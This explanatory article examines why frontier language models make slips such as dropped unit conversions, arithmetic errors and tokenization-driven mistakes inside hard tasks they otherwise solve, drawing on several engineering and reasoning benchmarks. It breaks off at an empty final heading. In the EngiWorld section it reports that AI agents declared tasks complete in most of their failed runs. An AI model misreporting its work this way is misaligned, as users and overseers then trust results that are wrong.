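# Why frontier AI models fail easy steps inside hard tasks they otherwise solve

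## What it means to fail an easy step in a hard task

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can now solve research-level problems in mathematics and physics, but they sometimes get a trivial part of the same work wrong. They drop a sign, miscopy a number from one line to the next, convert a unit incorrectly or overlook an obvious requirement.

Take a small engineering problem. Water flows at 30 litres per minute through a pipe with an inner diameter of 20 mm, and an engineer asks a model how much pressure the water loses along the way. The harder part is the physics: the model has to work out whether the flow is smooth or turbulent and pick the friction formula that fits. But first it needs the speed of the water, which is the flow rate $Q$ divided by the cross-section $A$ of the pipe:

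$$Q = 30\ \text{L/min} = 0.03\ \text{m}^3/\text{min} = 0.0005\ \text{m}^3/\text{s}$$

$$v = \frac{Q}{A} = \frac{0.0005}{\pi \times 0.01^2} \approx 1.6\ \text{m/s}$$

Suppose the model converts litres to cubic metres but forgets to divide by 60. It then gets a flow rate of 0.03 cubic metres per second and a speed of about 95 m/s, which is faster than a racing car. Pressure loss grows roughly with the square of the speed, so a speed 60 times too high can make the answer up to 3,600 times too high. Every formula is still correct, so a reviewer who spot-checks only the physics will find nothing wrong.

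The pipe problem is a composite task, meaning that its answer depends on many steps, some hard and some easy. An easy step, such as dividing by 60, is one that a competent person would do correctly without effort if it were the whole task.

### Four patterns that look alike

Reports that "AI fails at something easy" cover several different failures, and evidence for one of them is weak evidence for the others.

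Models sometimes fail an easy question even when it isn't part of a harder task. For example, a model might fail to convert 30 litres per minute even when the request involves no calculation about pipes or pressure. In *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, Metz (2026) describes a Sri Lankan software engineer, Anuradha Weeraman, who told various chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive. They told him to walk. The short distance suggests a choice between two ways for a person to travel, and that choice is the salient goal, the part of a request that stands out and has the most influence on the answer. The need to get the car there too is a hidden constraint, a requirement that the request implies but does not state. Such examples date quickly, and Metz writes that by April 2026 many of the weaknesses people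 had pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 were gone.

A model can also fail a task even though it can do each part separately. For example, it may correctly convert the flow rate, find the cross-section and apply the friction formula to supplied numbers when each is a separate question, but still get the full problem wrong. Researchers call the share of composite tasks that fail in this way the compositionality gap. The gap shows that something goes wrong when the parts are combined, but not which step failed. The model may have made a mistake in the conversion, or it may have planned the solution badly and left out a part it could have done.

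A model fails an easy step in a hard task when it gets the hard part right but makes a mistake in an easy step that spoils the answer, as in the pipe example. To see this in data, a researcher needs to know the correct value at each stage, which most tests of AI models don't record. *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) records these values. Its 150 templates generate engineering problems together with every intermediate quantity of a reference solution, called milestones. Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, scored 98.7% on final answers. Only 20% of its wrong answers lacked a milestone, compared with 63% to 78% for the four lowest-scoring models.

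Some of Claude Sonnet 5's near misses are probably due to rounding, because the milestone check tolerates an error of 0.5% and the final-answer check is usually stricter. Rounding to the specified precision is also an easy requirement, though missing it is less alarming than missing a factor of 60.

The last pattern is the reverse, a correct final answer despite a wrong step in the written solution. The model might write 0.005 cubic metres per second in one line and use 0.0005 in the next. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 step-by-step solutions to very hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 contained a false step. They point out that two errors can cancel, or that the model may have memorised or guessed the answer. The count of 24 is uncertain because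 the lead author had to settle the label himself in 16 of those cases. A false step in problems this hard is also not necessarily an easy one.

Gull and colleagues measure plain arithmetic more cleanly. A program recomputed the calculations each model showed, and in 14.3% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct answers it flagged at least one result that did not follow from the numbers beside it. The share for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was 0.6%, though that model also showed less arithmetic. A human expert judged 189 of the flags across the models and found that 171 were real errors.

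### Where "jagged" comes from

Writers often call all of this jagged intelligence. The adjective goes back to *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a working paper that Dell'Acqua and colleagues posted in September 2023. They gave 758 management consultants realistic work and let some of them use GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, the consultants who had it completed more tasks, worked faster and produced better results. On one task chosen to be beyond its abilities, 84% of the consultants without AI found the correct solution, compared with 71% and 60% in the two groups that had it. The "jagged technological frontier" is the uneven line between tasks within the model's abilities and tasks beyond them, which can look equally difficult to a person.

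Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, introduced the phrase "jagged intelligence" in July 2024. His example was a model that could not tell whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Within minutes, Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the 2023 paper, pointed Karpathy to it, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across the term there (O'Toole, 2026, *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list).

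Both phrases describe uneven skill across tasks, which is a broader problem than failing a step within one task. If a model lacks a skill, a user who learns this can stop asking for it. Unit conversion is well within the abilities of any current frontier model, but knowing that doesn't help the engineer tell whether this particular solution has dropped the 60.

### Slips and mistakes

In *Categorization of Action Slips*, a study of human error based on about a thousand recorded incidents, Norman (1981) defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend. In one of his examples, a driver going home from the university plans a detour to the fish shop. The two routes are nearly the same, and he misses the turn-off while thinking about something else. He arrives home without fish, although he knew the way to the shop and meant to go there. Forgetting to divide by 60 is also a slip, because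 Norman's list includes skipped steps.

Norman set aside errors in choosing goals and solving problems. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, James Reason calls errors of planning "mistakes". If actions don't go as planned, the error is a slip, or a lapse when memory is at fault. For example, a physician who means to write 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 has made a slip. If the actions go as planned but the plan fails to reach its goal, the error is a mistake, as when a physician adjusts a dose with the wrong formula, even if the arithmetic is done carefully.

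A language model's account of what it intended isn't reliable, so ability is a more workable basis than intention for telling slips from mistakes. If the model's plan is right and it reliably does the same step correctly when the step stands alone, a wrong execution is a slip. If it gets the step wrong every time, in any setting, it has the wrong rule, and that is a mistake. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that errors by people and by language models fall into similar categories, although the order of the material affected the models less, and less consistently. This gives some support for applying the human terms to models, but similar categories don't imply similar causes.

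Experts also slip in the middle of hard work, and the standard example is a unit conversion. In September 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter as it arrived at Mars after a nine-month journey. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the spacecraft occasionally fired its thrusters to shed momentum built up in its flywheels, and software on the ground reported the push from each firing to the navigators in pound-force seconds instead of the newton-seconds the specification required. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation program underestimated every push by that factor, and the small errors accumulated. The navigators had aimed to pass 226 km above the planet at the closest point, but the board's later reconstruction put the actual altitude at 57 km, below the 80 km minimum the spacecraft could have survived.

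The people working on the Mars Climate Orbiter were able to convert pounds to newtons, and the software on board the spacecraft did the same calculation in the correct units. In April 1999 the navigators noticed that something was off in the thruster data, but they tried to resolve it by e-mail instead of using the formal procedure for anomalies. In NASA JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, Edward Stone, JPL's director, spoke of "our inability to recognize and correct this simple error". The error was not purely a slip, because the investigation board also found that the software developers needed more training in following the specification and that nobody appeared to have tested the ground software from end to end. Still, the mission had done the hard part, flying to another planet, and failed because of a unit conversion taught in school.

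Reason argues that disasters like this one often result from an ordinary absent-minded slip made where slips can do serious harm. He warns against the common inference that a disaster must have been caused by a monumental blunder.

### How a model writes a solution

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a chunk of text, such as a short word, a piece of a longer one, or one to three digits of a number. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a program picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The model learns to do this mainly by practicing prediction. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes how the model gets a passage with the last word missing, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual word more probable. When a model writes "0.03" instead of "0.0005", the wrong digits become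 part of the text it uses to compute everything that follows.

Current models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, mainly because doing so improves their results. Reviewers can also read this reasoning, but Yeadon and colleagues, citing earlier studies, caution that the written steps may not match the computation that produced the answer.

The word "attention" causes confusion because it has two meanings. In the design of these networks, it is a mathematical operation that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one. People also use it loosely for whatever a model seems to give weight to in its answer. A chatbot that advises walking to the repair shop gave no attention to the car in the loose sense, but its answer alone can't show whether the mathematical operation had anything to do with the mistake.

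After learning to predict text, models go through further training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and an algorithm strengthens the tendencies that led to rewarded attempts. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Raschka (2025) explains in *The State Of LLMs 2025* that "verifiable" means deterministic methods can label an answer as correct. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that models trained this way learn by themselves to break problems down into intermediate calculations.

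For the pipe problem, an outcome reward would compare the model's pressure loss with the correct one and return pass or fail. A solution that left out the 60 would fail, as would one based on a misunderstanding of turbulence, but one with two errors that cancel would pass. A step-level verifier, a model or program that judges each step, could in principle distinguish all three.

Because a program picks each token partly by chance, the same model can get the same problem right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Two measures deal with this, and they are easy to mix up. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all $k$ attempts are right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

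$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = p^k$$

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a model that succeeds 75% of the time. In three attempts, its chance of succeeding every time is about 42%, and its chance of succeeding at least once is above 98%. In ten attempts, these chances are about 6% and almost exactly 100%.

The pass^k metric measures how far anyone can rely on a model, whereas pass@k measures only what the model can do. A slip is by definition an error in something the model can do, so pass@k for that step will be close to 100% after a few attempts, whether the model drops the 60 once in ten solutions or once in ten thousand. An engineer who asks once and uses the answer needs to know how often the model makes that error.

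## How often the easy step is the one that fails

EngTrace is a benchmark with a known correct value at every stage of a solution. In its 2026 comparison, the strongest models lost only about 2% of the marks on exam-style engineering problems. Experts who read a sample of wrong answers from four models mostly found sound engineering with a slip in the calculation.

### Which step went wrong in engineering problems

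Gull and colleagues generated 15 problems with different numbers from each of their 150 templates, which cover chemical, civil, electrical, industrial and mechanical engineering. Each of 11 models had one attempt at every problem, without a calculator or other tools, for a total of 24,750 responses.

A wrong final answer doesn't show why it is wrong, so three experts read each of 137 wrong answers from four of the models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemma 4 26B and gpt-oss-20b). They labeled each answer with the first kind of error that applied from a list of six, which began with hallucination (invented facts) and ended with calculation. A solution with both a wrong formula and bad arithmetic counted as a formula error. The "calculation" label therefore means that the experts found none of the other five kinds of error, so it fits the pipe example fairly well, since the physics there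 is right and the 60 is missing.

Most failures were labeled as calculation errors for three of the four models. Calculation was also the most common label for gpt-oss-20b, the weakest of the 11 models, but that model made the most conceptual errors too, such as choosing the wrong formula or setting up the problem wrongly. Conceptual errors were more common on harder problems, so easy steps probably account for a smaller share of failures as problems get harder. These proportions may therefore not hold for research-level work.

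The sample is also small, at 19 to 40 wrong answers per model. The experts read responses produced at the providers' default settings. For GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 26B, those settings did not include the extra reasoning that Gull and colleagues turned on for their main comparison.

That reasoning raised GPT-5.4 mini's score by 11.8 percentage points, to 96.9%, and on a subset of 450 problems it roughly halved the share of the model's correct answers that contained flagged arithmetic. On the same subset, the larger GPT-5.4 gained 4.6 points and reached 99.7%. Gull and colleagues also gave three models the governing equations. This raised gpt-oss-20b's score by 6.8 points but changed the scores of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini by less than 5 points in either direction. If those two models had been failing because they didn't know the formulas, the equations should have helped them more.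 Claude Sonnet 5 had little room to improve, though, so the result is stronger evidence about GPT-5.4 mini.

The five highest scorers (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-5.4 mini) gave 11,250 responses in total. Leaving aside those with no readable answer, 126 were wrong and 68 were partly right. Of the 126 wrong answers, 38 were within 0.2% of the correct value and failed only because the question had specified the number of digits. Another 5 were formulas, all from one template. Excluding these 43 leaves 83 wrong and 68 partly right, or 1.3% of the responses. Some of these must contain conceptual errors, so a slip in an easy step alone probably ruins fewer than 1.3% of answers, at least if rounding doesn't count.

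The 15 versions of each problem also help separate slips from mistakes. No model failed all 15 versions of more than five templates, so the models nearly always had a method that could work, but they didn't always carry it out. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved every version of 90% of the templates, Claude Sonnet 5 of 87%, GPT-5.4 mini of 72% and gpt-oss-20b of 31%. Changing the numbers can change the physics, for example by making a flow turbulent, which could explain why a model fails only some versions. Gull and colleagues therefore looked separately at 58 templates where every version needs the same derivation. Even there, each of the top five models solved some versions and failed others on 7% to 34% of the templates.

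Errors inside correct answers can be more common than wrong answers. An arithmetic check flagged 14.3% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct answers and 23.2% of Qwen3-235B-2507's. Qwen3-235B-2507 wrote about ten checkable calculations per response and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash about three, so these figures don't show which models are more careful. They also undercount flawed steps in general. In a separate set of responses, the arithmetic check and an AI judge together found only 36% of the flawed steps that experts had marked inside correct answers.

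### Small requirements in engineering software

Besides calculating the right number, an engineer has to save the right file, name things as the client asked and define a load in the form the specification calls for. In *EngiWorld*, Gao, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents (models that can take actions on a computer) on this kind of work. They built 1,301 tasks in 26 engineering and design programs, including AutoCAD, SolidWorks and Blender, and ran seven models on 306 of them. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 44.7 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 38.6.

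For most of the tasks, a program opens the finished files and checks each criterion, and the agent scores zero if a single one fails. An agent that gets one label wrong therefore scores the same as one that never got started, so the individual cases are more informative than the scores.

In one run, an agent had to pull on the end of a part and simulate the result. It carried the design from SolidWorks into Abaqus, a simulation program, and completed the analysis. But it entered the load as a pressure of 11.111 megapascals (newtons per square millimetre), and the task required a force or a displacement. The end face measured 30 by 3 mm, so the pressure amounted to

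$$11.111\ \text{N/mm}^2 \times (30 \times 3)\ \text{mm}^2 \approx 1{,}000\ \text{N}$$

which was about the right force. It would be easy to retell this case as an AI that confused pressure with force, but the agent had converted one into the other correctly. What it got wrong was a stated requirement about how to enter the load.

In another run, the agent worked through four programs and produced all 18 required files, including the final rendered image. But it gave a column in one table a different name from the one in the instructions. The checking program therefore couldn't find the diameter of a mounting hole, and the run failed before anyone could tell whether the geometry was right. In a third run, which did involve a conversion, the agent imported a drawing into SolidWorks and it came out at the wrong scale. The agent noticed and corrected the units, but after a crash it imported the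 drawing again and the error came back. It then spent the rest of its 300 turns trying to prepare the distorted part for simulation.

Agents often didn't detect their own errors. GPT-5.6 Sol declared the task complete in 87% of its failed runs, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 74%. In one of these runs, GPT-5.6 Sol designed a mount for a thermal camera's calibration target and left 3.7 cubic millimetres of material in a hole where the specification allowed 0.1.

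One comparison suggests that the models could often do the hard part. Gao and colleagues gave them four design problems, each in two versions. The stricter version prescribed the programs, the order of the stages and the 18 files to hand over, and all 28 runs failed. The looser version asked for the same design by any route, and 13 of 28 runs succeeded. So the models could often meet the engineering requirements, but never together with everything else the stricter version required. Some of those other requirements are easy, but others, such as passing a design model between four programs, take skill. Gao and colleagues don't report how many runs failed because of one small omission.

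### When a program does the arithmetic

By contrast, the models in one environmental science study didn't have to do the arithmetic themselves. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, collected 436 problems about the atmosphere from 13 textbooks. The model had to write a short Python program, which a computer then ran, instead of working out the answer in prose. An answer within 5% of the correct value passed. GPT-5.5 with reasoning solved 97.6% of the problems, and Qwen-2.5-72B, a much older model, solved 41.1%.

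When strong models failed, the cause was usually poor judgement about the science, which is the hard part of the task. They used a familiar method where the problem's conditions ruled it out, sometimes even when the problem explicitly prohibited it. Ran and colleagues also describe errors closer to slips, in which a model identifies the right formula but applies it inconsistently, loses track of a constraint after several steps, or states one parameter and uses another. Models with stronger reasoning still made these errors, but less often.

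Calculation was the main problem in EngTrace, but it could hardly have been the main cause of failure here, because Ran and colleagues had a computer do it. Their comparison of code and prose solutions to the same problems is a better test. Models that could write working code scored within about 3 percentage points of their prose results. The prose solutions contained lost signs and cut-off expressions that running code avoids, but on these problems such errors lowered capable models' scores by a few points at most.

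Code doesn't prevent every easy error, either. If a model forgets that a flow is in litres per minute, Python will divide 0.03 by the area of the pipe and return 95 m/s without raising an error. A slip like that would have counted against GPT-5.5, which failed only 2.4% of the problems for any reason. Both studies therefore put the rate of easy errors on textbook problems at a few per cent or less for strong 2026 models. They differ on which errors remain, probably because they differ in how much arithmetic the model does itself and how much judgement the problems demand.

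### Errors in converting units

Unit conversion makes up only a small share of recorded errors. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,049 wrong answers from 83 models on 35 datasets that include mathematics, medicine, tables and code. A language model labelled the first major error in each answer, and the labels were grouped into 17 categories. Logical reasoning errors were the most common, followed by missing required elements and computation errors. Unit conversion, which here includes percentages and temperatures, ranked fifteenth, so it can't account for more than one error in 15. In CMPhysBench, a set of condensed-matter physics problems, the share was about 2% or less.

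These figures don't show that models convert units reliably, because they are shares of all errors, and most questions about medicine or code don't involve a conversion. Measuring how often conversions fail would also require counting the successful ones, which a list of wrong answers doesn't contain. Labelling only the first major error in a solution also misses any conversion that went wrong later. Many of the models are old by now, too. Those that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare in detail include Claude 3.5 Haiku and two versions of Gemini 1.5.

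Another experiment presented the same quantity in several written forms. Of 301 residual errors by one small model, 265 were off by an exact power of ten. A wrong metric prefix or a misplaced decimal point produces that kind of error, while a misunderstanding of the problem rarely would. Because the result comes from a single small model, it is only weak evidence about frontier models.

ErrorAtlas also reports that about 44% of the errors on three hard benchmarks (MMLU-Pro, Omni-MATH and GPQA) were technical failures that had little to do with reasoning, such as a miscalculation, a miscount or a missing element. Many models therefore failed difficult questions for reasons other than the difficulty the questions were meant to test. However, a language model assigned the error labels. A second model preferred the assigned label 92% of the time, but this was a lenient test because the only alternative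 was a label picked at random.

### Easy questions on their own

If models fail easy steps because those steps sit inside hard tasks, they should do well on the same steps alone. ConsisEval, a 2024 benchmark by Yang and colleagues, pairs each question with a strictly harder one. When GPT-4 solved the harder question, it also solved the easier one about 92% of the time, the best result of any model at the time.

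Google researchers published a much broader test, *Humanity's First Exam*, in November 2026 (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It has 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute, such as how many mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but not the task. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools.

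Kelly and colleagues report several scores. The simplest, pass@1, is the share of single attempts that succeed. Family pass@4 is the chance of at least one success when the model tries each of the four questions in a family four times, which makes 16 attempts. Family pass^4 is the chance that all 16 succeed. To estimate it for one question, they take the number of correct answers $c$ out of six and calculate how often four answers drawn from those six would all be correct:

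$$\text{pass\textasciicircum}4 = \binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

They then multiply the results for the four questions, which makes the standard very strict. If a model answers three of the questions correctly all six times and the fourth five times, it gets 23 of 24 answers right. But pass^4 for the fourth question is $5/15$, so the score for the whole family falls to 33%.

| Model | pass@1 | Family pass@4 | Family pass^4 | Family pass^4, maths and symbols | Family pass^4, vision |
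|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 98.5% | 25.6% | 30.0% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

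Kelly and colleagues conclude that top models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, because family pass@4 is close to 100%. That seems too generous. A model needs only one success in 16 attempts across four different questions, so it can score 100% while always failing one of the four. This happens often. In their own breakdown, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came, on average, from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right.

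GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, had on average a 97.9% chance of answering a question correctly at least once in four attempts and a 97.5% chance of answering it correctly all four times. These figures are nearly equal, so the model must have gotten almost every question either right every time or wrong every time. Its consistent failures aren't slips, because there is no evidence that it can answer those questions. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 83.6% and 52.6%, so it often succeeded on one attempt at a question and failed on another.

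An AI judge also attributed most of the wrong answers (73%) to visual perception rather than calculation, mainly to misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Longer reasoning helped little with these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon moved from low to high reasoning effort, its family pass^4 rose only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks, compared with a rise from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks. The larger gain is consistent with what Gull and colleagues found in engineering, where reasoning removed many of the arithmetic errors.

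The judge found 132 clear slips by models carrying out a simple procedure on text. The smallest models from the three companies tested made 111 of them. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer.

These rates go out of date quickly. GPT-5.5 reached a family pass^4 of 51.7%, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 92.4% later in 2026. Part of that gap exists because Kelly and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to choose the questions. But Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 both came out after the questions were finished, and the score rose from 49.7% to 73.7% between those two versions.

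### Is the pattern an artefact?

A sceptic can argue that there isn't much to explain, because a task that is easy for people need not be easy for a language model. On this view, the failures are surprising only because we rank difficulty by human standards. The data from Humanity's First Exam support this. Across 19 kinds of task, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (a rank correlation of −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved, while models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy.

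People also make mistakes on easy tasks. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of four raters solved, but individual raters were still right only 90.8% of the time on the original questions in the final test. Several models scored higher than that on the full set. In EngTrace, experts solved problems by hand to check the templates, and 459 of their 504 comparable results came within 1% of the recorded value. Faults in early versions of the templates may have caused some of the larger differences in the other 9%.

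Selection makes the failures look more common than they are. People have little reason to post a chatbot's correct answer to a simple question, so the examples that spread online are the embarrassing ones. Humanity's First Exam grew out of such posts, and it also selects for failures. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts, and they applied a similar rule to the variants. They also required that a failure be shocking. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@1 on these questions is 97.8%, but it probably gets far fewer than 2.2% of everyday easy questions wrong.

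Choosing questions that models fail also collects broken questions. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question passes the filter. Kelly and colleagues had 251 families left after the test with human raters, and they had to discard 115 of them because of ambiguous wording, wrong official answers, unfaithful variants or grading problems. Other benchmarks have similar defects. Ran and colleagues audited AtmosSci-Bench, an earlier test in atmospheric science, and flagged 19 of its 67 templates as defective. In July 2026, OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, also found broken tasks. EngTrace's templates went through six rounds of review, yet when experts checked 86 verdicts of "incorrect", they confirmed only 75.

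These objections mean that scores on Humanity's First Exam aren't failure rates for ordinary use, and that a collection of viral screenshots is almost no evidence of how often models fail. Most of the exam's easy-question failures are visual, so it is also weak evidence about dropped signs and unit-conversion errors.

But the objections don't explain everything. A wrong official answer should make a competent model fail a question consistently. It can't easily explain why the same model gets the same question right on five attempts and wrong on the sixth, and about half of the shortfall on Humanity's First Exam comes from inconsistency like this. Human rankings of difficulty are also irrelevant when a model derives the correct result and then writes down a different one. The same applies to the arithmetic flagged in EngTrace, because a printed result that doesn't follow from the numbers beside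 it is wrong whether or not people find the sum easy. Gull and colleagues also took their problems from standard engineering course content and let a program choose the numbers, rather than selecting problems that models fail.

Multiple-choice tests can also hide slips. Ran and colleagues tested models on the 670 problems of AtmosSci-Bench, both with and without four answer options. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.5% with the options and 60.0% without them. The defective templates explain part of this drop, but after removing them and correcting for lucky guesses, Ran and colleagues still found gaps of 12 to 27 points across the models they compared. In some responses, the model calculated a value that was far off, wrote that it wasn't among the options and picked the nearest one, so a multiple-choice score can miss an error such as a dropped factor.

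The larger problem is that there is little evidence on how often models get the hard part right and fail an easy step, and none of these studies measures this directly for research-level work. Gull and colleagues come closest, but they studied 137 wrong answers to textbook problems, and their "calculation" label covers both trivial sums and long multiplications that most people would do on a calculator. Gao and colleagues describe only a handful of runs. A proper measurement would need the correct value at every stage, a human rating of how easy each step is, and a repeat of each failed step on its own.

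## The tokenization explanation: how models read and write numbers

One explanation for why models fail easy steps is the form in which they receive text. Before text reaches the network, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens and replaces each with an identification number. The model therefore never processes digits or letters the way a person does, and any step that depends on them is hard for it, even if it looks easy to us. In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) takes a strong version of this view, arguing that current models handle numbers as pieces of language instead of as mathematical values.

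Ni applies this to the question that caught Karpathy's attention, whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Tokenizers often turn 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". Because 11 is larger than 9, a model that compares the last tokens will choose 9.11. A child who hasn't learned decimals could make the same mistake, so the example is consistent with the tokenization explanation but doesn't establish it.

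### How a tokenizer splits a number

Most developers build their tokenizers with byte pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a large body of text. The results are haphazard for numbers, and Singh and Strouse (2024) explain in *Tokenization counts* that 710 may get its own token while 711 doesn't. OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 has a token for every string of one, two or three digits, and splits longer numbers into groups of three, starting from the left. Other developers use one token per digit.

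Suppose a model has to add 1234567 and 234567. Grouping in threes from the left gives these tokens:

| Number | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1234567 | 123 | 456 | 7 |
| 234567 | 234 | 567 | |

The numbers end in the same six digits, but they have no token in common. Their place values don't match either:

$$1234567 = 123 \times 10^4 + 456 \times 10 + 7$$

$$234567 = 234 \times 10^3 + 567$$

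If a tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, 1234567 becomes 123|456|7 and 234567 becomes 234|567. The first token counts ten thousands in one number and thousands in the other, so adding the numbers token by token gives the wrong answer. People group digits from the right, as in 1,234,567 and 234,567, so groups with the same place value line up. Then 567 + 567 is 1,134, which leaves 134 and carries 1, and 234 + 234 + 1 is 469. With the leading 1, the answer is 1,469,134.

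Without commas, the model has to write that answer as 146, 913 and 4. The first token depends on all of "123", the first two digits of "234", and whether the digits further right carry into it, which they don't here.

Singh and Strouse tested whether this matters by putting commas into the numbers, which forces the tokenizer to group digits from the right. They gave the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 90 additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, with eight solved examples each time. Commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well, so familiarity with commas alone doesn't explain the improvement.

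The errors also followed the token boundaries. When the numbers were written without commas and the answer had more digits than either of them, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of the sums right. In nearly all its wrong answers, the first three digits were correct and the fourth, where the second token starts, was wrong. Having more carries makes a sum harder for people, but it had no clear effect on GPT-3.5. The model largely avoided these errors when the prompt had it repeat the numbers with commas before answering. The effect of the commas was weaker in GPT-4 but grew again in GPT-4 Turbo.

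### Additions of up to 100 digits

In the most detailed study of such errors, *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) at Google generated 100 random addition problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits, with both numbers the same length, and told each model to write only the answer. Every model that worked without code became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most already got a noticeable share wrong at 20 digits. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the error rates are out of date, but the kinds of error are still informative.

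Bie and colleagues found that two kinds of error accounted for most wrong answers. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted left or right. For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5679006. They counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched the sum with one number shifted by up to ten places, which would rarely happen by chance.

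The other kind is a close carry error, in which the model fails to carry from a column that adds up to 10 or carries from one that adds up to 9. For example, it might give 20 for 11 + 19, missing the carry from 1 + 9, or 39 for 10 + 19, wrongly carrying from 0 + 9.

| Model | Digits per token | Share of errors that were misalignments or close carries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4% |
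| Claude Opus 4.1 | up to 3 | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | up to 3 | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | up to 3 | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6% |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mostly misaligned the numbers. (Bie and colleagues inferred the token sizes of Claude and Gemini from the token counts that the companies' software reports.)

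Two findings connect misalignment to tokens. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was divisible by three, which leaves no shorter token at the end. When models misaligned two numbers, the most common shift was the length of one full token, which is three digits for Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o and one digit for the Gemini and Gemma models.

Both numbers in each of these sums had the same length, so the tokenizer split them in the same places and their tokens lined up, unlike those of 1234567 and 234567. A final carry can still make the answer one digit longer, so that its tokens no longer line up with those of the numbers being added, as in Singh and Strouse's experiment. But that can happen at any length, so it doesn't explain why lengths that are multiples of three are easier. The short leftover token itself seems to cause trouble for GPT-5, and nobody has shown why.

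Carry errors look more like bad luck. Suppose a model has the same chance $p$ of getting each close carry wrong, whatever happened at the others. If a sum contains $n$ close carries, then

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-p)^n$$

About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are close carries, so a 75-digit addition has about 15. If the chance $p$ of an error at each close carry is 1%, the model gets 86% of such sums right. To test this, Bie and colleagues took sums with exactly 15 close carries, chose $p$ for each model to match its overall error rate, and counted how many close carries it got right before its first error. The formula predicts that a model gets exactly $i$ right before its first error with probability $p(1-p)^i$. This often matched the results well, particularly for Gemma 3 27B. Several other models were less likely to go wrong at the last close carry than the formula predicts, so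 their errors weren't fully independent.

### Is the tokenizer to blame?

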